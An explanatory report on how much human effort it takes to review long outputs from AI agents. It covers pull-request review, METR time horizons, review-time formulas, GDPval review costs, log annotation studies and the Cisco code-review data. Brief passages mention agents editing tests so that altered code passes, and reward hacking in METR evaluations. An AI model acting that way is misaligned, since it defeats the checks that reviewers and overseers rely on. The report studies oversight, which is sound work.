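# The human cost of reviewing long AI agent outputs, and the limits of inspecting work after it is done

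## What is reviewed when an AI agent finishes a task?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by editing files or running programs. A person writes an instruction, the agent works for minutes or hours, and then somebody has to spend time and attention deciding whether to accept the result. Most of what researchers know about this review effort comes from software, because software projects record each change, who reviewed it and what someone later had to repair.

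### From instruction to merge

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers enter a discount code at checkout. The agent reads the existing code, edits nine files and runs the shop's automated tests. Two tests fail, so it keeps editing and rerunning the tests until they all pass. It then opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes submitted for review before anyone merges them into the shared codebase. The changes don't affect customers until a person approves them.

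The reviewer gets a diff, which lists every line the agent added or deleted but doesn't show why the agent chose this design over another. The agent's summary may give the reason, but a reviewer who relies on it has to trust the agent's account. Passing tests show only that the program does what somebody thought to test, and an agent can edit the tests too. In *Agentic Code Review*, an essay for working programmers, Osmani (2026) advises reading changes to the tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may alter the program's behaviour and then "fix" the test to match. The reviewer may also get a log of the agent's steps, which for an afternoon's work can easily be longer than the diff.

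Osmani thinks the largest difference from ordinary review is that the reasoning behind the change is missing. A human author has already thought about the change and can answer questions about it. Agents also reason, often visibly, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose of each change from the code alone. One developer whom Osmani quotes described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani considers this a fixable problem with the tools and wants reviewers to refuse any request that lacks a statement of purpose, a diff of readable size, the test output and proof that someone ran the program. The agent could also list the options it ruled out. This would probably save the reviewer a lot of guessing, but it would add more text to read, and because it would only record how the agent went about the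 task, the reviewer would still have to judge whether the change was needed.

The colleague can now approve the request, send it back with comments or close it. A point where a person can accept, correct or stop the work is a checkpoint. The discount-code task has one checkpoint, at the end, and the review there is post-hoc inspection, which means judging finished work from the result and any record of how the agent made it. The programmer could have added an earlier checkpoint by asking for a plan before any code. Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer whom Osmani describes, has moved nearly all the human effort to the planning stage. Chen writes detailed plans, lets 20 to 30 agents work on them for hours at a time, and ships around 40 pull requests a day with an automated check in place of line-by-line reading. Osmani adds that Chen works alone and has no decade-old system to break, and that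 most programmers are not in that position.

Researchers evaluate reviews with a few measures that are easy to confuse. If the colleague spends an hour on a 400-line diff and finds four defects, the review rate, or the amount of material covered per hour, is 400 lines an hour, and the found-defect density is ten per thousand lines. The detection rate is the share of the defects present that the review finds, and it can't be calculated from those two figures. It would be 80% if the diff held five defects and 10% if it held forty, but the review record would be the same. A low found-defect density can therefore mean clean code or careless reading. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing how many defects were there, which usually means planting them or waiting to see what breaks later.

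### From Fagan's inspections to the pull request

Code review began as a much more formal process. Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described the first widely used method in a 1976 article on design and code inspections. A team of about four people, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester, studied the material before meeting. In the meeting, one of them paraphrased the code aloud while the others looked for errors, and the moderator recorded each error's type and severity. The programmer was supposed to fix the errors only after the meeting, and the moderator then checked the fixes. Fagan kept sessions to about two hours because he thought people became less effective at finding errors after that.

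An inspection of this kind takes several people away from their work at the same time. Open-source volunteers in different countries could not meet, so they emailed proposed changes to a list, where anyone could reply. GitHub, a code-hosting site that opened in 2008, put the proposal (called a pull request), the discussion and the merge button on one web page, and companies adopted the same format. Today one or two reviewers typically read a pull request alone, when they have time, with no preparation stage or meeting. They also seldom log defects the way Fagan's moderators did. Researchers have millions of timestamps and comments from pull requests, but very little direct evidence about detection rates.

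Osmani points out that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. This is partly why lighter review worked, since reviewers kept pace without anyone planning for it. But an agent produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a few paragraphs.

Code review does more than find defects. Reviewers learn how the system fits together by reading each other's changes, so if the person who wrote the checkout code leaves, somebody else understands it. Review also keeps people accountable, because the programmer knows that a colleague will look, and the colleague's approval puts a second name on the change. Osmani makes this point by noting that nobody can page a model at 3 a.m. when the system fails. These purposes vary with the setting, and a programmer working alone on a project without users has no team to teach. But for a team, an automatic check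 that caught every defect would still leave part of review undone, since the team could merge only correct code for a year and end up with a system that none of its members could explain.

### How long a task agents can finish

The longer the tasks an agent can complete unaided, the more work reaches the reviewer at once. The best-known measurement of this task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%.

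In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about twelve hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had too few long tasks left that the model failed. In May, METR added a notice that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

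Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026, using a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure presumably refers to the usual 50% success rate. According to Cotra, the length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

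The week is how long the task would take a capable person new to the codebase, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the codebase would need less time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a reviewer may receive a week's worth of work the next morning.

The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, many of which are estimates for the longest tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time typically differs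 from another's. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out a different problem: multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more serious doubt is whether the suite resembles ordinary work. Its original tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. When METR's researchers scored agents' work holistically, performance dropped substantially. The November update added some tasks that need judgment, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue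 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the two companies. In Faisal's summary of the argument, agents with an 80% success rate handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general capability score, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

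The two views differ less in what they mean for review than they seem to, because people have to check the work in both cases. If METR's suite is a good guide, people will be handed week-long pieces of work. If Naam is right, agents fail on much shorter tasks once the work gets messy, and a person has to find out which ones. Even on METR's own tasks, success depends on the particular task as well as its length. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. A reviewer who sees only the finished work isn't told which of these groups the task belongs to.

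The thousand or so runs in a METR evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. This is partly because equipment breaks and partly because several people have to check the runs that look like reward hacking, where the agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task.

Longer tasks mean more work to review at each checkpoint unless the number of checkpoints grows too. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the longest tasks agents can manage grow about tenfold per year. If people hand over tasks of that length and look only at the end, each review covers about ten times as much work as it did a year earlier. They could instead stop the agent after every five hours' worth of work, which means eight checkpoints for a forty-hour task. Each review then stays the same size, but the reviewer does eight of them, and the agent may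 sit idle while it waits for each one. Sensible stopping points can also be hard to find. By METR's definition, a long task can't be trivially split, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. One example of a long task is debugging a system where each repair uncovers the next fault, and a half-finished repair is difficult to judge.

As agents improve, a team could keep assigning one-hour tasks instead of longer ones, and more of those tasks would succeed. Each checkpoint would then cover the same amount of work, and reviewers would have fewer mistakes to find.

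### When checking afterwards is enough

Post-hoc inspection protects people only if someone finds and corrects the mistakes before they add up to serious harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated a condition of this kind in the post *low stakes alignment*. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so what matters is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano defined the term this way to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making sure the model never departs from that objective disastrously. In a low-stakes setting, a single departure is tolerable because it becomes training data for the next round.

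awestover, in *low vs high stakes alignment*, restates the condition with two quantities. One is the delay before new data can influence training, perhaps one to three months. The other is a bound on how much any single action can cost, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Call the bound *ε*, and let *N* be the number of actions the system takes before a correction arrives. The total loss is then at most *N* × *ε*. The setting is low-stakes when this product is small.

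The same calculation applies to reviewing an agent's code. Review can only limit *N*, not *ε*, the harm one bad action can do, and how much it limits *N* depends on the detection rate and the spacing of the checkpoints. Suppose an agent keeps making the same kind of mistake and each review has a 50% chance of catching it. The mistake then lasts for two reviews on average, which means 10 hours of flawed work if there is a checkpoint every five hours' worth of work, and 80 hours if there is one every 40. At a detection rate of 10%, the averages rise to 50 and 400 hours. This comparison favors the longer interval because it assumes that reviewers catch as large a share of the defects in a big change as in a small one.

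The discount code passes the test fairly comfortably. If the code gives customers too much money off, the shop loses some revenue until an employee notices and reverses the change. Osmani sorts software by "blast radius", meaning what happens when it breaks, which corresponds roughly to *ε*. The answer would be different if the agent had access to the live customer database, where it could delete records before opening a pull request. The shop can lower *ε* without changing the agent by giving it a copy of the database and keeping backups.

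Backups don't help with a mistake that nobody notices. If the new checkout code stores card numbers where an outsider could read them, each sale adds a little to the eventual damage, and a reviewer who approved the change in the first week has little reason to look at it again.

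## How long does it take to review longer work?

The discount-code diff was 400 lines long. An agent that works for several days might produce 4,000, and there is no simple rule for how much longer a person needs to review them. Some of the reviewer's effort is the same for both changes, some grows in proportion to the number of lines, and some can grow faster than that.

### Fixed and growing costs

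The reviewer first has to learn the context: what the request is for, how the checkout works now, and which other parts of the shop depend on it. This takes about the same time for 40 lines as for 400, if both changes stay inside the checkout. The time also depends on the surrounding codebase. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item that the agent had not touched. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Farrag's program missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher. Pull requests by people showed a similar pattern.

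Reading the diff takes time roughly in proportion to its length. Running the program takes a fixed setup time, plus a few minutes for each new feature the reviewer tries. The time spent discussing corrections depends on how many problems the reviewer finds, so it also grows with length if long changes have as many defects per line as short ones.

Fixing problems can take longer than finding them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 pull requests that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects, and found none ready to merge. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, or 26 minutes if the code already passed the project's tests. The projects' own maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the same tasks. These are rough guesses about an early-2025 model, but they suggest that code can still need a lot of work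 even when its core is correct.

As a change gets longer, the work of checking how its parts interact can grow fastest. A 400-line diff divided into 100-line pieces has four pieces and six pairs that might conflict. A 4,000-line diff has forty pieces and 780 pairs, which is 130 times as many pairs for ten times the lines. Nobody checks every pair, and in well-organised code most pieces have nothing to do with each other. But one file might apply a discount before tax while another applies it after, and each would look correct by itself.

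A simple formula puts these costs together:

R(L) = a + bL + cL²

Here R is the review time, L is the length of the change, a is the fixed time each review takes, b is the time added by each extra unit of length, and c is the time for checking interactions. The formula is an illustration, and the numbers in the table are invented. In the table, L is in hundreds of lines, a is 30 minutes, b is 15 minutes (just enough to read 100 lines at 400 lines an hour), and c is a quarter of a minute.

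| Lines changed | Fixed (min) | Reading (min) | Interactions (min) | Total (min) | Minutes per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 15 | 0.25 | 45 | 45 |
| 400 | 30 | 60 | 4 | 94 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 150 | 25 | 205 | 21 |
| 4,000 | 30 | 600 | 400 | 1,030 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 4,030 | 40 |

Review time per line falls at first, because the fixed time is spread over more lines, and then rises as the time spent on interactions grows. It is lowest where L equals the square root of a/c, which is about 1,100 lines with these numbers. The 4,000-line change takes about 17 hours, compared with a little under 16 for ten unrelated changes of 400 lines each. Splitting a change saves time only if the pieces are unrelated. If they all belong to one feature, somebody still has to check the interactions between them, and the reviewer may spend the fixed time ten times, so the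 total could reach nearly 22 hours.

Guidance on code review commonly recommends a pace of 300 to 400 lines an hour, so reading a 4,000-line change takes about 10 to 13 hours, or 7 to 14 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. In a survey reported in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of research software engineers spent no more than five hours a week on review, so one such change would use up at least two weeks of their reviewing time. If the reviewer needs ten minutes at the start of each later session to remember where they were, that adds another one to two hours.

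The squared term is the most doubtful part of the formula. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model of the human effort in AI-assisted work, has no squared term. In that model, people's review time grows in proportion to the size of the task when software can't check the result, and their total effort stays about constant for routine work that software can check. Proportional growth would be right for code in which each piece interacts with only a few others, since the number of interactions then grows no faster than the number of lines.

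Length can be a poor guide to difficulty. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which discusses AI in scientific research, argues that nobody can tell from an output's length how long it will take to evaluate. The time also depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows about the field and what happens if the result is wrong. The same is true of code, where a bug that takes a person a week to track down may need only a ten-line fix. A reviewer could read that fix in two minutes and still not know whether it is correct.

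### Predicting effort when a pull request arrives

If size determined review effort, a project could predict which pull requests would need the most effort before anyone opened them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 33,707 pull requests by coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin, drawn from 2,807 public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The researchers measured effort as the total number of reviews and comments on a request, including those from bots, and labelled the top fifth as high-effort. They then trained a model to identify these requests from information available when they were created, such as the number of changed lines and files, the file types, the length of the description and the agent that wrote the request.

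The correlation between size and effort was about 0.6. Dao and colleagues evaluated the model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high-effort request above a random lower-effort one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When they trained on older requests and tested on newer ones, the full model scored 0.96 and size alone scored 0.93. On projects the model had not seen, the full model scored 0.83 and size alone scored 0.65. Much of the apparent predictive power of size therefore came from knowing the project, since a 500-line change may start a long discussion in one project and none in another.

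The other features helped most with fairly large changes. Among requests of 124 to 324 lines, half of those in the top fifth of the full model's ranking took a lot of effort to review, compared with a third when the researchers ranked by size alone. Across all requests, a team that looked only at the top fifth of the model's ranking would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. This is probably good enough for deciding which requests need a senior reviewer.

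It is much harder to predict the effort a particular request will take. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, studied the same collection of agents' requests together with requests by people. Features known at submission explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in the time until merging. Predictions of merge time were off by 24 hours on average. They point out that a large routine change may need little discussion, while a small one may raise a design question that takes days to settle.

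None of these measures gives the hours spent reviewing. An approval without comments adds one review to the effort score, whether the reviewer read the diff carefully for two hours or approved it after two seconds. This matters because *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. Time to merge can overstate review time, since it includes nights, weekends and waiting for a free reviewer. Dao and colleagues also found that 28.3% of the agents' requests merged within a minute of opening. That is too little time to review most of them, but the developer who ran the agent may have read the code beforehand, which the project's records wouldn't show.

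Bots had little effect on the high-cost labels, 99% of which stayed the same when Dao and colleagues left out the bots' messages.

### Reviewing office work

At least one study outside software has measured review times. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks in its public subset, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a completed version. The experts reported their own working times, which other experts checked, and software timed the graders. Review therefore took 27% as long as doing the task. A summary table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours to do these tasks, which would lower the share to 19%.

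The researchers used these times to estimate whether AI would save an expert any work. In the simplest case, the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the time the expert needs to do the task, and w is the share of cases in which graders preferred the model's version to a human expert's. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, although the model itself was about 90 times as fast as the expert.

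The expert has to review every draft, usable or not, so a weak model wastes time. With these averages, trying the model saves time only if w exceeds about 28%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so an expert who tried it on every task would have taken longer than one who never used it. If the expert could keep asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one was good enough, the estimated speed-up would rise to 1.39.

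The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that a bad draft must be completely redone. Other experts who looked at the GPT-5 outputs that had lost most often judged them acceptable but not as good as the human version. An office could often use such a draft as it was or repair it in a few minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculated the result without assuming a full redo and found a speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure allows no time for repairs, so nearly all the time it counts is spent on review.

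The review time also only approximates what a manager would spend. The graders ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, so they had more to read than someone reviewing a single draft, but they could also compare the drafts with each other. They weren't responsible for what happened afterwards. As Lijo notes, the calculation treats their review as perfect, and nobody counted the mistakes they missed.

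The average doesn't show how review time changes with length, even though the tasks ranged from half an hour to 100 hours of work. But the models' win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. On a long task, the expert is therefore more likely to have to redo the work, and redoing it takes longer.

Lijo models how long a sensible person would keep checking a draft. The model assumes that if the draft has a defect, the chance of not having found it falls exponentially with checking time, and κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find it. The best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the chance that the draft has a defect and q† is the level below which checking isn't worthwhile. This level equals κ divided by the extra time lost by missing a defect instead of repairing it. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and the extra time lost is 590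 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. For a draft with a 10% chance of a defect, the best checking time is then about 12 minutes.

Lijo doesn't apply this model to longer work, but it is simple to extend. Suppose a draft is ten times as long, so that a defect takes ten times as long to find and the chance of having one rises from 10% to 65%. The best checking time becomes 102 minutes. The share of drafts released with a defect rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, because the reviewer stops when further searching is no longer worth the time. Ten separate short drafts would take 123 minutes and let through about as many defects in total, so length itself adds neither checking time nor missed defects. This result follows largely from the model's assumptions that each draft has at most one important defect, that its parts don't interact, and that reviewers don't get tired.

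Newer studies of office work don't isolate review time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same 220 tasks and reports how long an expert working with AI took on each, but that time combines setting up, prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents typically needed 7 to 12 minutes for tasks that auditors were estimated to finish in 2 to 12 hours. These estimates leave out the senior auditor's review, which is needed to work out how much of the time difference a firm could keep.

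### Finding the error in an agent's log

When an agent fails, the finished work often doesn't show where it went wrong, so someone has to read through the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this effort in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* while building the Who&When dataset. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer questions that required web searches, files and similar tools. For each log, an expert had to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

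Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, including the time they spent discussing uncertain cases and checking each other's answers. Most of the logs came from automatically generated teams and had no more than ten steps, although the longest of the others had 130. Even a short log can take this long because a single step can involve several websites, and the expert may have to visit each one to see whether the information was missing or the agent overlooked it. Even after this work, the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The researchers also left out many logs from their more elaborate systems because they were too long and complicated to annotate, so the average probably understates the time needed to review long logs.

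These experts already knew that every run had failed. A reviewer who has to decide whether a run succeeded may stop early when nothing looks wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) timed twelve employees of a technology company as they reviewed finished runs by a web-browsing agent and judged whether the answers were right. They took a little under four minutes per run and were correct about three-quarters of the time. The researchers had asked them to keep to five minutes, so the times can't show how long people would need to review a longer run.

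The best recent figures for long logs come from *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that judge computer work. Its 850 logs have a median of 121 steps. By its own account, the company that prepared them spent 1.7 hours per log on a first review, a quarter of an hour on classifying mistakes and another 1.2 hours on a second review. People recorded themselves doing all of this work, and the screen recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes per log. The first review therefore took almost nine times as long as the work itself. Part of the reason is that the reviewers were preparing a benchmark and had to check each task against a nearly identical one, which a manager wouldn't do.

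The 27 minutes and the three hours can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the people were doing different tasks, and Who&When consists of text conversations while AgentHorizon has a screenshot for each step.

Other researchers use AI to help them read the logs. *SearchAuditor* (2026) calls it "prohibitively slow" to read its failed logs from end to end without guidance, as they average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Claude Opus 4.6 marked suspicious passages first, and a person then checked each one. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 logs and more than 63,000 steps, also used AI to draft labels, but two people still reviewed each failed log in full. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude did all the annotation. Because of this help, newer datasets reveal less about how long a person would take alone.

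Even with more time, reviewers might not agree on what went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students searched long failed runs for the step that caused the failure. When two of them reviewed the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed only moderately about which steps were errors, even though they had to cite evidence for each one. Agreement was much higher in *Failure as a Process*, but both annotators started from the same AI draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

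### Review minutes and task length

No published study appears to measure directly how review time changes as agents' tasks get longer, though several come close. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed to produce the code that 41 main contributors merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of work by this measure. The estimates don't include the time anyone spent reviewing the code. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compares similar estimates with the time seven METR employees spent on their tasks, but that time includes all their work with the agent, of which review is only a part.

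To test this directly, researchers would give reviewers finished work from one-hour, ten-hour and forty-hour tasks and measure how long they take to accept or reject it. The researchers would also have to plant defects and count how many the reviewers find. Otherwise, a reviewer who skims the forty-hour task in 30 minutes would look like evidence that long work is quick to review.

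## Do reviewers miss more in larger changes?

The common advice to keep a change under 200 to 400 lines comes mainly from one study, which the software company Smart Bear finished at Cisco in May 2006. Programmers still cite it as proof that reviewers miss more in larger changes, but it counted only the defects that reviewers found, so it can't show how many they missed. If reviewers do miss more in larger changes, a reviewer would spend longer on a 4,000-line change from an agent and also miss a larger share of its defects. Better evidence supports a related claim, that reviewers miss more when they read too fast.

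### The Cisco study

For ten months, about 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing software, before it went into the shared codebase. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, or about 1,280 lines per review. Smart Bear describes the procedure in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Reviewers used Smart Bear's Code Collaborator, which showed the old and new code side by side and let them click on a line to comment on it or log a defect. The author couldn't check in the change until every reviewer agreed that no defects remained. The program recorded the number of lines, the person-hours and the defects logged.

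The researchers considered the log of defects unreliable, according to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which goes through the study's chapter in a Smart Bear book. Instead, they picked 300 of the reviews at random, read the discussions, and counted a defect whenever the review led to a change in the code that wouldn't have happened otherwise. A clearer comment could therefore count as much as a fix for a crash. By this definition, 61% of the reviews found no defects. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, and the reviews that found any ranged from 10 to 130.

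In the best-known result, reviewers found the most defects per line in changes of under 200 lines, often several times the average, and far fewer in longer ones. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the maximum. Speed seemed to matter too. Reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer. Smart Bear thought that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

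Smart Bear also told reviewers to stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most. Conley reports that the study found effectiveness dropped steeply after about an hour. The AgileConnection article derives the one-hour limit partly from the other two limits, that nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour. But those limits don't imply it, because a careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs two hours for 400 lines.

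The drop in defect density in larger changes is hard to reconcile with how fast reviewers read and found defects. They found about 15 defects an hour, and 94% of reviews stayed under 20 an hour whatever the size of the change. The researchers also saw no clear relationship between a change's size and reading speed. Density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the number of lines read per hour, so if neither depends on size, density shouldn't either. Smart Bear noted that a few small reviews had especially high hourly defect rates.

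Chance could also explain part of the pattern. If a reviewer finds two defects in a 30-line change, the density is 67 per thousand lines, about twice the average. A reviewer would have to find 67 defects in a 1,000-line change to reach the same density. The highest densities will therefore appear among the smallest changes even if reviewers are equally careful with all of them. But chance alone wouldn't lower the average for large changes, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

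The steady hourly rate explains most of the result on speed. Fifteen defects an hour at 450 lines an hour comes to 33 per thousand lines, almost exactly the average. A reviewer who reads faster and still finds 15 an hour will fall below that average.

Smart Bear sold Code Collaborator, the software used in the study. This probably matters most for the company's claim that reviews with Code Collaborator found as many defects as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. As Conley notes, nobody formally inspected the MeetingPlace code for comparison. The advice on size is less useful for selling the product, and its main weakness is Smart Bear's interpretation of the data.

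### Two explanations for the same counts

Smart Bear used the density of defects found to measure how effective a review was. It began by reasoning that when two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects has done better. This works because both had the same number of defects to find. It doesn't work for comparing a 200-line change with a 1,000-line change, because they are different code and nobody knows how many defects each contained.

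Suppose reviewers find an average of 1.6 defects in 200-line changes and 2 in 1,000-line changes. The number of defects found per thousand lines falls from 8 to 2. The table shows two situations that would produce these counts.

| Assumption | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Detection rate | Defects present per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal defects per line | 200 | 2 | 1.6 | 80% | 10 |
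| Equal defects per line | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 |
| Equal detection rate | 200 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 50% | 16 |
| Equal detection rate | 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 4 |

If all code has the same number of defects per line, reviewers are much worse at finding them in larger changes. Reviewers are equally good at finding defects in small and large changes if the small ones have four times as many per line. A mixture of the two explanations is also possible.

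Small changes could plausibly have more defects per line than large ones. Many of them are repairs to complicated code, where each line is easy to get wrong. Large changes often include renamed files, routine tests or code that a tool generated. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) cites earlier studies in which larger pieces of software had proportionally fewer defects.

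Reviewers may also look harder at risky code. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that teams give such code to their best people and then review it with extra care, "calling out every little thing". The change would then have a high defect density both because the code is difficult and because reviewers record more trivial problems. Cohen used this example to explain why managers shouldn't judge developers by their defect counts, and it is an equally good reason not to judge reviews by them.

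Smart Bear interpreted low defect density in opposite ways in the same study. In large changes, it concluded that reviewers were overlooking defects. Density was also low in the roughly 15% of reviews where the code's author had added notes to guide reviewers, never exceeding 30 defects per thousand lines and most often zero. For these reviews, Smart Bear concluded that authors had noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, leaving fewer to find. In a sample of these reviews, it had seen reviewers arguing with the notes and thinking about other parts of the codebase. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical, and wanted to know how often they found defects in the lines that had notes, which the study didn't report.

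How often people should check an agent's work depends partly on which explanation is right. Take the earlier example of an agent that repeats a mistake until a reviewer notices it, and suppose that every 200 lines represent five hours of work. If reviewers have a 50% chance of catching the mistake in a change of any size, the average is 10 hours of flawed work when they review every 200 lines and 50 hours when they review every 1,000. If detection falls from 80% in the smaller changes to 20% in the larger ones, the mistake lasts for an average of 1.25 small reviews or five large ones, which is about 6 or 125 hours of work. Waiting for the larger change makes the damage 5 times as great if the detection rate is constant and 20 times as great if it falls.

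Experiments with planted defects could tell the two explanations apart, as could records of the defects that turned up later.

### Reading speed and preparation

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used records that allow a much closer estimate of the real detection rate. The records came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers write a series of small programs and log every defect they find. The programmers review their own design and code, then compile and test the program. Defects they find only at these later stages count as missed by the review. The estimate is still somewhat too high, because it leaves out defects that nobody ever found.

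Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Better programmers may read at a different speed and also find more of their defects, which would make speed look important when it isn't. The researchers therefore controlled for each developer's ability and for other features of how the programs were written. They also used mixed models, which allow for lasting differences between individuals. Review speed still had a significant effect on the share of defects removed. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of the design defects and more than half of the code defects.

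These controls don't establish the direction of the effect. Finding and recording defects takes time, so a reviewer who finds many will seem slow. The programmers also chose their own speed. An experiment that assigned people to read quickly or slowly would be more convincing. The result is still better evidence than the Cisco chart, because it compares the defects found with an estimate of the defects present.

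At 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours and a 4,000-line change takes 20. Few people seem likely to keep to that pace. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), the earlier dissertation behind this work, found that teams could review consistently and still go faster than the recommended rate. Program size, programmer ability and a disciplined process made a significant difference to software quality, but years of experience and the choice of programming language did not.

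Laitenberger and colleagues studied reviews at Lucent, a telecommunications company, that were closer to ordinary work because coworkers were checking each other's code. Lucent's Nuremberg site had records of more than 300 reviews, including 101 of code. Typically, three reviewers prepared alone and then met to log the defects. Among code reviews of equal size, one standard deviation more preparation time was associated with 0.56 standard deviations more defects found. Among those with equal preparation time, the corresponding figure for size was only 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

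At Lucent, preparation time rose with the size of the code, then levelled off. The researchers thought fatigue was the likely reason, because the company set no limit on the number of reviewers, but deadlines could have had the same effect. In either case, each line of a large component got less attention than each line of a small one. This is stronger evidence than anything in the Cisco study that scrutiny per line falls with size, though the Lucent records can't show how many more defects reviewers missed as a result.

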